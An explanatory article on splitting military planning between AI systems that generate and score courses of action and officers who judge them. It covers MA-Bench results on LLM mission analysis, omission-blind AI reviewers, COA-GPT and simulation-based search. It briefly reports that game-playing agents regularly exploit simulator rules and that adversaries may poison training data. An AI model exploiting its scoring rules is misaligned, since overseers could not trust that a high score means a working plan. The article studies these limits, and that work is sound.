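# Dividing military planning between AI that searches for options and people who judge them

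## How military plans are made, and why the work might be divided

In military planning, a headquarters decides what its forces will do, where, when and why. Officers have long done this with maps, estimates and argument. Armed forces have now begun to give part of the work to artificial intelligence (AI). Software proposes and tests more candidate plans than any staff could, while officers keep the judgements about escalation, allies, law and ethics. The argument for dividing the work this way is older than the software, and starts from a bottleneck in how staffs plan.

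### From a mission to an order

A commander plans with a staff of officers who specialise in areas such as intelligence, operations, supply and communications. In the US, headquarters that combine several services use the Joint Planning Process, and Army units use the closely related military decision-making process, or MDMP. Both follow the logic given in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0* planning course, in which planners work out how (the ways) to use military capabilities (the means) to achieve objectives (the ends), and consider the risks. Both have seven steps, which differ mainly in name.

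Suppose a higher headquarters orders a task force to seize a port within ten days so that reinforcements can land there. The staff first gathers documents and maps and works out how much time it has to plan. Next comes mission analysis, in which the staff states the problem, its limits, its assumptions and its risks before proposing any plan. For the port, the staff asks which roads can bear tanks, whether a neutral neighbour will let aircraft cross its territory, and which targets the rules of engagement put off limits. The commander adds a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired result, called the commander's intent, to guide subordinates when the plan breaks down.

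The staff then develops courses of action (COAs). Each COA is a candidate plan that specifies which forces do what, where, when and to what end. One COA for the port might land troops from the sea, and another might send an armoured column overland. The staff drops any COA that fails any of a few basic tests. One test is viability, meaning that the task force could carry out the plan with the forces, fuel, weapons and time available, even if doing so would be unwise.

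The staff tests the surviving courses of action (COAs) in a wargame, a structured simulation of conflict in which players make decisions and see their consequences. In a headquarters, this often involves officers around a map. One moves the friendly forces, another responds as the enemy, and the first then reacts. Someone must decide the outcome of each clash, which wargamers call adjudication. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (Kase, Hung and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop in which the staff evaluates and modifies its COAs until one or more emerge with the best chance of success. The staff then compares them on criteria such as speed, expected losses and simplicity, often in a table with a weight for each criterion. The commander picks one, changes it or sends the staff back to work. The last step is to write the decision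 up as an order for subordinate and neighbouring units.

Each step builds on the one before, so mistakes carry forward. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that errors early in the MDMP become "increasingly problematic as planning continues". If the staff wrongly assumes that the neighbour will allow overflight, every COA that depends on air cover rests on that error, and the wargame will not reveal it unless a player questions the assumption.

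### Why there are usually about three options

Staffs usually develop only two or three COAs, mostly because of the labour involved. Army staffs try to wargame each COA against at least the enemy's most likely response and its most dangerous one, so three COAs require at least six games and thirty would require at least sixty. At two hours a game, six games take 12 hours and sixty take 120, which is five days of work around the clock. Subordinate units are waiting for the result, and an Army rule of thumb reserves two thirds of the available time for their own planning.

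Kase and colleagues say the process takes days or weeks even with so few options, and they criticise its rigid assumptions. Skill is also scarce. The U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process* handbook is meant to reverse poor trends that the Army observed in training exercises, and it compares the process to a crew-served weapon, which takes time and practice to master.

When the staff draws up only a short list of options, it never learns what the fourth or fortieth would have looked like. Officers also joke about lists made up of one favourite and two plans nobody would choose. More computing therefore looks attractive. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) counts faster planning and a larger number of courses of action (COAs) among the main benefits of AI. In US Air Force experiments, software has since drafted options far faster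 than human teams.

### Exploration and interpretation

When the work is divided, the machine generates, varies and tests many courses of action. The machine may be a conventional search program or a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text, including plans and assessments. The search also needs a scoring function, which is a formula or model that ranks the plans and is descended from the staff's weighted table.

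People do the interpretation, deciding what the options mean politically, legally and morally, and which to accept. Suppose the overland route to the port cuts across a corner of the neutral neighbour. A program can calculate that the shortcut saves two days, but a person still has to decide whether the crossing would be escalation, which is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. The answer depends on what the governments involved regard as significant, and the same column of tanks may alarm one government but not another.

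How much interpretation a plan needs depends on its level. Tactical planning concerns battles and engagements, such as how a battalion takes a bridge. Operational planning combines battles into a campaign, such as taking a port, then the road inland, then the airfields. Strategic planning ties the campaign to national aims, including whether to fight at all and what peace to accept. A battalion receives its goal from above and soon finds out whether it holds the bridge, so researchers can score a tactical plan fairly easily. In strategy, the goal is often in dispute and the result may take years to appear. Most measured results on AI planning come from tactical or staff tasks, and a good score on those is weak evidence of how well AI plans strategy.

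### Seventy years of dividing the work

The idea of giving people and machines the tasks that suit them is usually traced to a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts, which listed what each did better. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force precisely, repeating routine tasks, computing and doing many things at once. People were better at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. The list compared people with the machines of the time, and much of the human column is now out of date. Few people would now expect human memory to outperform a database, for example, but judgement is the entry that later versions of the list have kept.

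J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who later helped found interactive computing, developed the list into a working partnership in "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960). He had kept a record of his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparatory work such as finding data, converting units and plotting graphs. He also noticed that he had chosen problems more by how much clerical work they required than by how intellectually difficult they were. A staff that stops at three COAs is in a similar position. Licklider proposed that people set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers do the routine work in between. He gave the example of a commander who had to wait days for a programmer and a printout, and who would lose the battle before planning had properly begun.

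The US Department of Defense took up the theme between about 2014 and 2016 in the Third Offset, a strategy for countering Chinese and Russian military advances with new technology. (Nuclear weapons were the first offset and precision-guided weapons the second.) Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense who led it, named human-machine collaboration as one of its main parts. His favourite example was freestyle chess, in which players may consult computers. Two amateurs using ordinary computers had beaten grandmasters at it. Chess is an easier case than military planning, though, because both players can see the whole board and nobody disputes what counts as winning.

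Defence writers have since distinguished collaboration from teaming. A policy guide for the US and UK defence ministries, which The Republic of Agora (2024) reposted, uses "collaboration" for shared cognitive tasks, particularly decision-making, and "teaming" for carrying out operations together. The Atlantic Council (2023) prefers to widen "teaming" to include decision-support software with no physical form. Planning counts as collaboration under either usage, and also as teaming under the wider one.

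Later comparisons of people and machines read much like Fitts's list. *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?* (2017) credits machines with exhaustive and unbiased use of formal models, and people with experience and a sense of how events may unfold. It also predicted that machines would have trouble explaining their reasoning or telling a persuasive story about it. LLMs have since become very good at telling persuasive stories, whether or not those stories reflect the actual calculation. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) still recommends dividing the work by comparative advantage, on the ground that no training set can cover every factor that might affect a decision to use lethal force. None of these lists explains why judgement should become more important as machines improve, so the debate turned to economics for an explanation.

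### Why cheap prediction might raise the value of judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the military technology scholar Jon Lindsay make the best-known version of the economic argument in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), an article in *International Security*. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), their earlier essay, lays out the argument step by step.

The argument begins with complements, which are goods that people use together. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and so want more butter. Machine learning, on this account, has made prediction cheaper. Prediction here has its statistical sense of "filling in missing information" from available data, so it covers recognising a tank in a photograph as well as estimating how a battle will go. A decision also requires data, judgement and action. Judgement means specifying which outcomes are worth having and how much each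 is worth. Data and judgement complement prediction as butter complements bread, so the argument implies that people will want more of both as prediction gets cheaper.

A little notation makes the separation plain. Decision theorists often value a plan *a* as

V(a) = Σ p(s | a) × u(s)

where p(s | a) is the probability of outcome *s* if the commander chooses plan *a*, u(s) is the worth of that outcome, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. Prediction supplies p and judgement supplies u. Return to the port, with invented numbers. The overland plan has an 80 per cent chance of taking it and a 10 per cent chance of bringing the neighbour into the war. The sea landing has a 60 per cent chance of success and a 1 per cent chance of a wider war. Let the port be worth 100 points and let a wider war cost *c* points. The overland plan scores 80 − 0.10c and the landing scores 60 − 0.01c, so the overland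 plan wins only while *c* is below about 222. Better prediction can sharpen the percentages. It cannot tell the commander whether a wider war is twice as bad as losing the port or fifty times as bad.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation where people can decide in advance how much each outcome is worth, because one judgement can then govern thousands of decisions, and authority can concentrate at the top of the organisation. Where cases vary too much for this, someone must judge each prediction as it arrives, and authority spreads downwards. They compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, while diabetes or depression calls for a doctor who knows the patient.

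The 2020 essay combines the difficulty of the judgement with the supply of data:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clearly defined judgement** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

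Goldfarb and Lindsay put planning and strategy in different categories, so even under their scheme the case for dividing the work between AI and people applies to only part of command. Their classification of planning as a task with plentiful data is also generous. Sensors and supply records produce plenty of data, but there is no record of a thousand past wars against the same opponent. Simulators can fill the gap only with cases that reflect their designers' assumptions.

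Engines and artillery mechanised action, and digital networks then automated much of the collection of information. Each change moved human work elsewhere. Precision weapons, for example, allowed smaller forces but required more complex command. In their 2022 article, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to have the same effect. Junior personnel will have to check the data behind a prediction and consider its political context, and organisations will need more coordination. Opponents will also adapt, and may poison the data, change the problem that the AI has learned to solve, or attack the cohesion of an alliance so that its members can no longer agree on what they want. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore predict uncertainty, friction and controversy where others had foreseen fast robotic wars.

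This argument is theoretical and draws on commercial experience and military history. It includes no experiment measuring how the value of a commander's judgement changes when prediction becomes easier. It also explains only why a headquarters might need more judgement, and the headquarters may fail to supply it, particularly if its officers develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

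### Choosing what to predict

The main objection is that prediction and judgement cannot be cleanly separated, because choosing what to predict is itself a judgement. In the port example, if nobody asks the software how likely the neighbour is to enter the war, *c* drops out of the sum. The overland plan then scores 80 and the landing 60, so the overland plan looks like the obvious choice. None of the predictions is wrong, but a commander reading the two scores would have no sign that a political question had been left out.

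Gallitelli recounts how the Pentagon under Robert McNamara, defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, came to treat the enemy body count as a measure of progress in the Vietnam War. Even this choice of what data to collect rested on a view of what winning meant, and the totals were little help in judging the Viet Cong's determination to keep fighting. Units also inflated the figures to please their superiors. According to one later historian, only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the measure effective.

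Goldfarb and Lindsay accept much of this objection. In their 2020 essay, people decide "which predictions to make", and planning and managing operations involves a mixture of judgement and prediction. The objection therefore weakens the slogan more than the economic argument. If framing the question also takes judgement, making prediction easier raises the value of judgement before the search as well as after it. Having the machine work first and officers review the results would bring people in too late.

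A stronger version of this worry is that machines are taking over the framing as well. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing "elements of judgment deeper into the system", and *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* argues that agency emerges from the interaction of people and AI, so studying either alone misses it. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) goes furthest. It considers LLM agents, which pursue a goal through many steps without instructions for each, and contends that a person could oversee them only through another AI tool, which would have to make interpretations of its own. It rejects the reply that people exercise enough judgement when they develop and test the system, because judgement exercised too far from the outcome no longer secures safety or responsibility.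 The worry is most acute in targeting, where time is short. A planning staff usually has longer and can read a plan before anyone acts on it, though this is less reassuring as the number of plans grows.

*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) divides the work more finely than Goldfarb and Lindsay do, into prediction, evaluation against a criterion, organisational judgement about which grounds matter, and authorisation to act on them. In military planning, filling in the comparison table is evaluation, and a machine can do it competently even if nobody has established that the table has the right columns. Choosing the columns is organisational judgement. A staff does much of this during mission analysis, a step at which language models have so far done poorly in tests. The commander's approval of the plan is authorisation.

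## Stating the problem before the search begins

In the notation used earlier, a search program looks for the plan *a* with the highest value V(a) in F, the set of all plans that break none of the rules in the program's instructions. Somebody has to define both V and F before the search starts, and most of that definition comes from mission analysis.

Suppose the staff planning to seize the port forgets to write down that the neutral neighbour's territory is off limits. F then includes every route that crosses it. When officers sketch three COAs by hand, the omission may do no harm, because someone will probably object when a colleague draws an arrow across the border. A program that tests ten thousand routes will find such a route and rank it first if it saves two days. A larger search therefore makes a gap in the problem statement more dangerous, because it is more likely to find a plan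 that depends on the gap.

### What mission analysis has to produce

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) treats the directives from higher headquarters as the boundaries of the problem. The staff turns those directives, along with the intelligence and the list of available forces, into several products. American doctrine asks for much the same ones. For the port, they might look like this:

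| Product | What it records | Port example |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | What the order demands (specified), what it requires without mentioning (implied), and what the mission cannot succeed without (essential) | Seize the port; clear mines from the harbour; open a berth for the reinforcements |
| Constraints and restraints | What the force must do, and what it must not do | Finish within ten days; stay out of the neighbour's territory |
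| Facts | What the staff can rely on | The harbour can unload two ships at a time |
| Assumptions | What the staff must treat as true to keep planning | The neighbour will allow overflight |
| Risks | What could go wrong for the mission or the force | The enemy sinks a ship in the harbour mouth |
| Information requirements | What the commander needs to know before deciding | Has the neighbour moved troops to its border? |
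| Decision points | Where or when the commander will have to choose | On day four, continue by road or switch to a sea landing |

The doctrine sets rules for assumptions and risks. An assumption has to be logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue, and the staff must not use one to dismiss a critical problem such as an enemy capability. If an assumption proves false, the staff needs an alternative plan. The staff can describe the causes and consequences of a risk at this stage but cannot rate its likelihood or impact, which depend on COAs that do not exist yet.

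The facts may already be in a document, but somebody also has to work out what they imply and what to do about them. In NATO's example, the fact is that the available ports can handle only limited traffic. The staff deduces that heavy forces cannot deploy through them quickly, and concludes that it should send units ahead to expand the ports and prepare alternatives.

NATO expects the commander to take part personally in mission analysis and to validate its results. The staff may propose the most important information requirements, but only the commander can approve them.

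### How MA-Bench tests this step

An AI's mission analysis is hard to test because there is no set of correct answers to check it against. A coding benchmark can run the code to see whether it works. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that military success has many dimensions, including risk to the force and how well tasks serve the objectives.

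*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by checking whether a brief contains the conclusions a competent staff would reach. The companies Scale AI and Data Machines released the benchmark in October 2026. It has ten invented crises set in real places. For each one, planning experts wrote a packet of ten to twelve documents, such as intelligence summaries, legal annexes and the commander's initial guidance. The packets run from about 36,000 to 243,000 characters. They are deliberately incomplete, and some of their figures conflict. A language model receives the packet and a list of twelve parts to cover in a brief of up to 3,000 words.

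The experts also wrote 1,257 pass/fail requirements, between 74 and 170 for each crisis, and sorted them into three tiers:

- **Tier 1** requirements appear outright in a single document.
- **Tier 2** requirements combine several facts.
- **Tier 3** requirements are planning judgements that the model must infer.

Another language model, GPT-5.6, marks each brief against the requirements without seeing the packet. It gives no partial credit.

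Some requirements matter more than others, so each has a weight. A critically important item is worth 9 points, an important one 5 and a slightly important one 2. There are also negative items, which describe specific wrong moves, such as presenting a moderate-confidence intelligence assessment as confirmed fact. A brief loses 5 points for making a detrimental move and 9 for a critically detrimental one. The score is

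S = (Σ wᵢ for positive items met − Σ |wⱼ| for wrong moves made) ÷ Σ wᵢ for all positive items

A small example rubric for the port has three positive items. The brief should identify the neighbour's territory as off limits (9 points), list mine clearance as an implied task (5) and note the harbour's unloading rate (2). One negative item penalises treating overflight permission as settled (−9). A brief's score is its total points divided by 16, the sum of the positive weights, so a perfect brief scores 1. A brief that meets the first two requirements and avoids the mistake scores 14 ÷ 16, or 0.875. One that meets all three but makes the mistake scores (16 − 9) ÷ 16, or about 0.44. One that makes the mistake and meets none of the requirements scores about −0.56.

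The penalty is far weaker in a real rubric than in this example. The positive items in the whole benchmark total 7,196 points, or about 720 per crisis, so one critically detrimental move lowers an average brief's score by only a little over 0.01. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore report the number of wrong moves separately, and a commander should probably look at that number before the score.

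### What the models found and missed

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did best of the twenty models, with 62 per cent of the items right and a weighted score of 0.574. The percentage includes credit for wrong moves it avoided. The weakest model scored about 0.30. The margin of error is about 0.08 either way, so the order of models with close scores is not reliable.

Models did worse as the work moved from finding facts to making judgements. Pooled over the sixteen models in the main comparison, the pass rate on positive items was 58 per cent for stated facts, 49 per cent for conclusions that combined several facts, and 33 per cent for inferred judgements. Every model showed this decline.

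Scores varied in a similar way across the parts of the brief. Models met 72 per cent of the requirements on constraints and restraints, which the documents usually spell out, but only 42 per cent on assumptions, 38 per cent on decision points and 31 per cent on the commander's critical information requirements. The low scores are worrying for anyone hoping to hand over the whole step, because a staff needs those three products to notice when a plan is going wrong.

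About 60 per cent of the failures on positive items were omissions, and under 2 per cent were incorrect or unsupported statements. These figures come from a keyword search of the judge's explanations, which left 28 per cent of failures unclassified. The design also raises the omission figure, because positive items test for whether something is present. Wrong statements show up mainly in the negative items, where the models did not do especially well either. They made an average of three to five of the listed wrong moves per brief, about two of them critical.

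Some omissions came from the word limit. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed it, the average score rose by about 0.10, and Claude Opus 5 rose from third place to first with a score of 0.699. But a real staff brief has a limit too, and deciding what to leave out is part of writing one. Models that stayed within the limit were also weakest on information requirements and decision points.

More reasoning effort gave no consistent gain. Moving from the low to the high setting changed the scores of five models by at most 0.08, raising some and lowering others. GPT-6 Astra used nearly 150 times as much reasoning text on high as on low, yet scored slightly worse on high than on medium. Stronger models usually beat weaker ones from the same family, so scores may well rise as models improve.

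### Why reviewers miss what is missing

A reviewer can check a claim such as "the neighbour has granted overflight" against the documents, but if the brief never mentions overflight, the reviewer has to think of the subject independently, and nothing in a fluent, well-organised brief prompts them to. Citations do not solve this. One brief in the benchmark cited the right paragraph three times without naming the partner governments listed in it.

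Having another language model do the review does not solve the problem either. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify text removed from a document, and they did poorly. They improved substantially when a placeholder marked each gap. This fits the explanation that a model's attention mechanism, which relates pieces of text to one another, cannot relate anything to text that is absent. A reviewer cannot add placeholders without already knowing where the gaps are.

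*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) planted mistakes in answer keys and asked three older models to repair them. The models caught 71 to 86 per cent of the wrong entries. The two smaller models restored only 10 and 15 per cent of the missing entries. The largest restored 38 per cent, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions for every answer key with no mistakes.

Clinical notes are a closer parallel because, like planning briefs, they condense a long record into a short document that others act on. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight designs of AI reviewer on pairs of notes, one correct and one with a single planted flaw. The reviewers ranked the correct note higher 79 to 94 per cent of the time when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would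 be right 50 per cent of the time.

The evidence on people is more mixed. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. When a diagram left out whole categories of fault, people should have put more weight on "all other problems", but they hardly did. Experienced garage mechanics were insensitive to the gaps too. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject adjusted more, but still not fully. However, Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

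The most useful remedy so far is to list what should be there and then check each entry. With this method, the better of two systems that Fox and colleagues tested flagged 37 per cent of the notes with omissions, at a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent. That is a real improvement, but the system still missed most of these notes. The method also requires a list, which the clinical systems could draw from a transcript of the consultation and which experts had written for the MA-Bench judge. A headquarters facing a new crisis has no such list of the judgements it needs to make, and mission analysis consists mostly of drawing one up.

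### Keeping two missions apart in Gulf Guardian

Gulf Guardian, one of the benchmark's crises, shows how a missing judgement can affect a plan. Cuban authorities are killing civilians. Russia and China veto a United Nations resolution to protect them, and the US president declares a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast without UN approval. The president also orders the military to plan for operations ashore and regime change, but it may not carry out those plans without a further decision. According to the packet, the legitimacy of the civilian-protection case is now a strategic centre of gravity, a source of strength on which the operation depends.

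One Tier 3 item, worth 5 points, tests whether the brief identifies the tension between these two directions. To pass, the brief must state that the two have to stay separate both in fact and in perception. It fails if it leaves out the tension or merges regime change into the current operation.

Suppose a brief lists both as tasks, and each entry is accurate and sourced. A search that rewards plans for serving both tasks would tend to favour moving landing ships and ground troops close to Cuba immediately, because this would shorten any later invasion. That move would also support the claim by Havana, Moscow and Beijing that protecting civilians was a pretext. The scoring function would not penalise the plan, because the brief never stated the separation as a restraint.

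Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give no pass rate for this item. The item also shows that the boundary between the tiers is blurred. Tier 3 judgements are meant to be absent from every document, but a sentence in the packet states almost explicitly that regime-change planning must stay separate, so the model mainly has to recognise that the sentence matters and include it in the brief. A neighbouring item, on how protecting civilians would weaken the Cuban regime's hold on power, is a clearer case of inference. Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's vulnerabilities in one section and called for the release of evidence of the killings in another, but never connected the two.

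### How much weight the results can bear

The biggest limit of MA-Bench is that it includes no briefs written by people. A planning team needs a week or more to write one, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues spent their experts' time on the requirements instead. The best model scored 62 per cent, which means it leaves a lot out, but nobody has yet tested whether people would leave out less. A human staff might meet 90 per cent of the requirements or 55 per cent.

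Ten synthetic crises are also a small sample, and all of them follow American joint doctrine. The benchmark grades a staff document at the operational level. It does not test whether the resulting plan would work, let alone whether the strategy behind it is sound.

Four qualified planners graded the same 190 items and agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They split evenly on 26 items. On the other 164, the AI judge's grade matched the majority's 78 per cent of the time. Agreement was much weaker on the most serious wrong moves, so the counts of wrong moves are less reliable than the counts of omissions.

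Scale AI also has a commercial interest. Breaking Defense (2025) reported on the company's work for the Pentagon on Thunderforge, a system meant to automate staff processes, help draft plans and run AI wargames. Scale AI's marketing calls American planning an "1803 process", and the company has published a paper promoting AI agents for command to British, NATO and EU readers. Low scores for general-purpose models could help a company that sells more elaborate systems built around such models, although they do little to promote AI planning itself. Scale AI has released the packets, requirements and graded briefs, so outsiders can check the work.

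A small trial at the US Army's staff college offers a rough version of the human comparison that MA-Bench lacks. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) reports that 14 students took about five hours to do a mission analysis, while two students with AI agents took two hours. The experimenters rated the AI brief as 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent excluding slides that relied on maps and diagrams. They thought the AI brief's problem and mission statements were clearer, but it lacked risk assessments, which they traced to gaps in the agents' instructions. This was one trial with no independent grading, but it does show that using AI to state the problem moves the difficulty to an earlier step, where people must tell the agents what to cover and may leave something out.

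### Who should write the problem statement

There are two reasons for people to write the core of the problem statement, even though none of this proves that officers are better than models at mission analysis. First, a model lacks the authority to decide for the government whether regime change must stay separate from civilian protection, which depends on what the government wants and what risks it will accept. Second, officers who only read a machine's draft are likely to correct its contents without noticing what is missing.

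The commander and staff should therefore write their own short list of restraints, critical assumptions, decision points and political tensions before opening the model's draft. Meanwhile, the model can do what it does best, which is to extract what the packet states outright, such as the limits on the force and the higher headquarters' intent. The staff can then check each list against the other, since the model may well have found something that tired officers missed. Anything that appears on only one list needs an explanation before the search starts. This takes time, but the three hours saved in the staff college trial would offset much of it.

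## How a machine searches for courses of action

Suppose the task force ordered to seize the port has ten units, and the staff can think of twenty assignments for each, such as taking one of the roads, guarding a bridge or staying in reserve. Two units give 20 × 20 = 400 combinations, and ten units give 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³. A program that tested a thousand plans a second would need about 325 years to test them all. This count leaves out timing and the enemy's actions. If each unit receives a second order halfway through the operation, the number of plans rises to 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶.

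Every method therefore samples the plans instead of covering them. If a program draws *n* plans at random, the chance that at least one of them belongs to the best fraction *p* is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where "best" means only that the scoring function ranks those plans highest. Three hundred draws give a 95 per cent chance of finding a plan in the top 1 per cent. Finding one of the top one-in-a-million plans with the same confidence takes about three million draws. Fairly good plans are easy to find, but exceptionally good ones require either a very large search or a well-directed one.

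Officers can also reduce the number of plans to search. If they allow only five sensible assignments per unit, fewer than ten million plans remain, and the same program can test them in under three hours. But this may rule out the surprising plan they wanted the computer to find.

Early planning software relied heavily on rules that experts wrote by hand. One example is CADET, a US Army project of the 1990s. It turned a commander's sketch of a course of action into detailed tasks, estimated the enemy's reactions and planned responses to them (*Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, 2015). *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) argues that such systems worked well until they met something new, such as an unfamiliar weapon or tactic, and then needed long and expensive manual rewiring. Machine learning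 appeals largely because it could reduce that manual work. Recent systems usually combine a method for proposing plans, a simulator that plays them out and a scoring function that ranks the results.

### Drafting plans with a language model

A language model proposes plans by writing them. Its drafts resemble plans that people have written before, which gives it a better starting point than random combinations. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, built an early system of this kind at the US Army's research laboratory, using two versions of GPT-4 that newer models have long since overtaken. It works in five steps:

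1. The model receives excerpts from military doctrine and the two commands it may give a unit: move to a point and fight whatever is on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit.
2. An officer supplies the mission, the terrain and the position of every unit, as text or as text with an image.
3. The model writes one or more COAs, each with a name, a short explanation and one command for every friendly unit.
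4. The officer picks one and asks for changes in plain language, and the model rewrites it.
5. Once the officer approves the plan, a simulator plays it out several times and reports the score and the losses.

The experiment's simulator was a modified version of *StarCraft II*, a commercial strategy game. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy seventeen enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The scoring function added 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It subtracted 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat across a bridge.

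Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times. Even without human comments, the text-only version had a higher average score than the earlier AI programs they tested. The best of those programs had trained on 112,000 simulated battles, whereas COA-GPT produced a plan in seconds. Scores rose further and varied less after two rounds of human feedback, and the best version scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert's average. It also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because each unit followed a single order for the whole battle, while the expert and the earlier programs could adjust as they went.

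The test was easy in several respects. The enemy followed a script, with ground units defending fixed positions at the crossings and aircraft flying a set patrol. The game is mostly deterministic, so fifty runs of five plans reveal little more than five runs would. Every plan received the same two pieces of human feedback. In the second, a person told the model where to send the scout and told it to split the other ground units into two groups and advance on both enemy artillery units. The improvement may therefore come more from the person's plan than from the model's skill at revising its own.

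The simulator ran only after the officer had approved a plan, so the model did not use its results to improve the draft. In a fuller version of the method, the model would read the results, change the plan and try again. That would be a real search, closer to the older technique of learning from many simulated battles.

### Learning from simulated battles

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. It observes the situation, acts and receives a numerical reward. Over many battles, it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, to increase its total reward.

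According to *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), searching for courses of action is difficult because an agent has to solve three problems at once. It has to apply its experience to new situations (generalisation), try unfamiliar actions instead of repeating what has worked (exploration), and work out which earlier actions led to a result (credit assignment). For example, if a port falls on day eight, the agent has to determine whether the air strikes on day two or the feint on day five led to its capture.

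An agent also needs an opponent. In self-play, it competes against copies of itself, so the opposition improves as the agent does. The best-known successes come from Go. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an account by David Silver, a creator of the Go program AlphaGo, in which self-play accumulates millions of small discoveries. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then abandoned some of them for its own, which professional players now study. Military planners would like AI to find similarly unexpected courses of action.

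Go is a favourable case, however, because its rules fully define the game, so a strategy that wins inside the program also wins on a real board. Goecks and colleagues describe research that compared ten games with ten command-and-control processes and found that the military tasks were very different from many of the games, mostly because games have fixed, well-defined rules that AI agents regularly exploit.

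Agents also need a lot of training. Goecks and colleagues wanted a simulator that was realistic, ran faster than real time and could run in many copies at once. They found none that met all their requirements, so they adapted *StarCraft II* and a military simulator called OpSim. Their trained "artificial commanders" outperformed human and doctrine-based baselines, but in limited tactical scenarios. An agent may also need retraining when the terrain or the forces change, whereas an officer can give a language model a new list of units. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* recommends a modest use of reinforcement learning in mission planning, to find routes for uncrewed systems, with operators reviewing the results.

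### Connecting language models to combat models

GenWar, a project at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), combines a language model with the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM), a much more detailed simulator than *StarCraft II*. The US military already uses AFSIM to model weapons platforms and conflicts. Normally an analyst writes down how the forces should behave, codes this into AFSIM, runs the simulation and studies the output to see what performed best. APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) reports that a language model was able to take over the analyst's part in this loop.

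The first scenario had two friendly players and one enemy player, and a person or a language model could fill any of the three roles. APL says the method could cut the time needed to plan and run a wargame from months to as little as a few days, and that the team has set up a new scenario in under two weeks. Bob Chalmers, the project's technical lead, compares the AI to officers who draw up and test three plans for a commander, "but over thousands of variations instead of a few".

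In the later version, GenWar Sim, a player describes a move in ordinary language and the software converts it into a simulation that AFSIM can run. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) announced a dedicated laboratory for the work that October and said AI players that propose and test their own moves were still to come. Trade reports have since described work to adapt GenWar to classified networks, where it could use sensitive data about adversaries, according to NextGen Defense.

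This design is attractive because AFSIM, rather than the language model, calculates whether a missile hits. It uses its models of the weapons and sensors, and an analyst can trace the result. The language model can still invent other parts of the simulation. If a player orders a ship to "screen the convoy", the language model has to choose a position, a distance and a rule for when to fire, and AFSIM will calculate the consequences even if the choice is poor. Physical models are also little help in predicting whether an enemy commander would retreat or a neighbouring country would join the war. All the claims about GenWar's speed come from APL, which has an interest in its success, and the laboratory's announcements include no measurements of how good the resulting plans are.

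### Making the simulator faster

Detailed simulation is slow and takes many resources. The US Naval War College used it to help decide outcomes in Global 21, its largest wargame. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk) reports that the simulation and AI tools together required significantly more computing, staff, expertise and physical space. A search that has to run a battle thousands of times needs faster simulations. *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Air Force looked in late 2025 for simulations that ran 10,000 times faster than real time.

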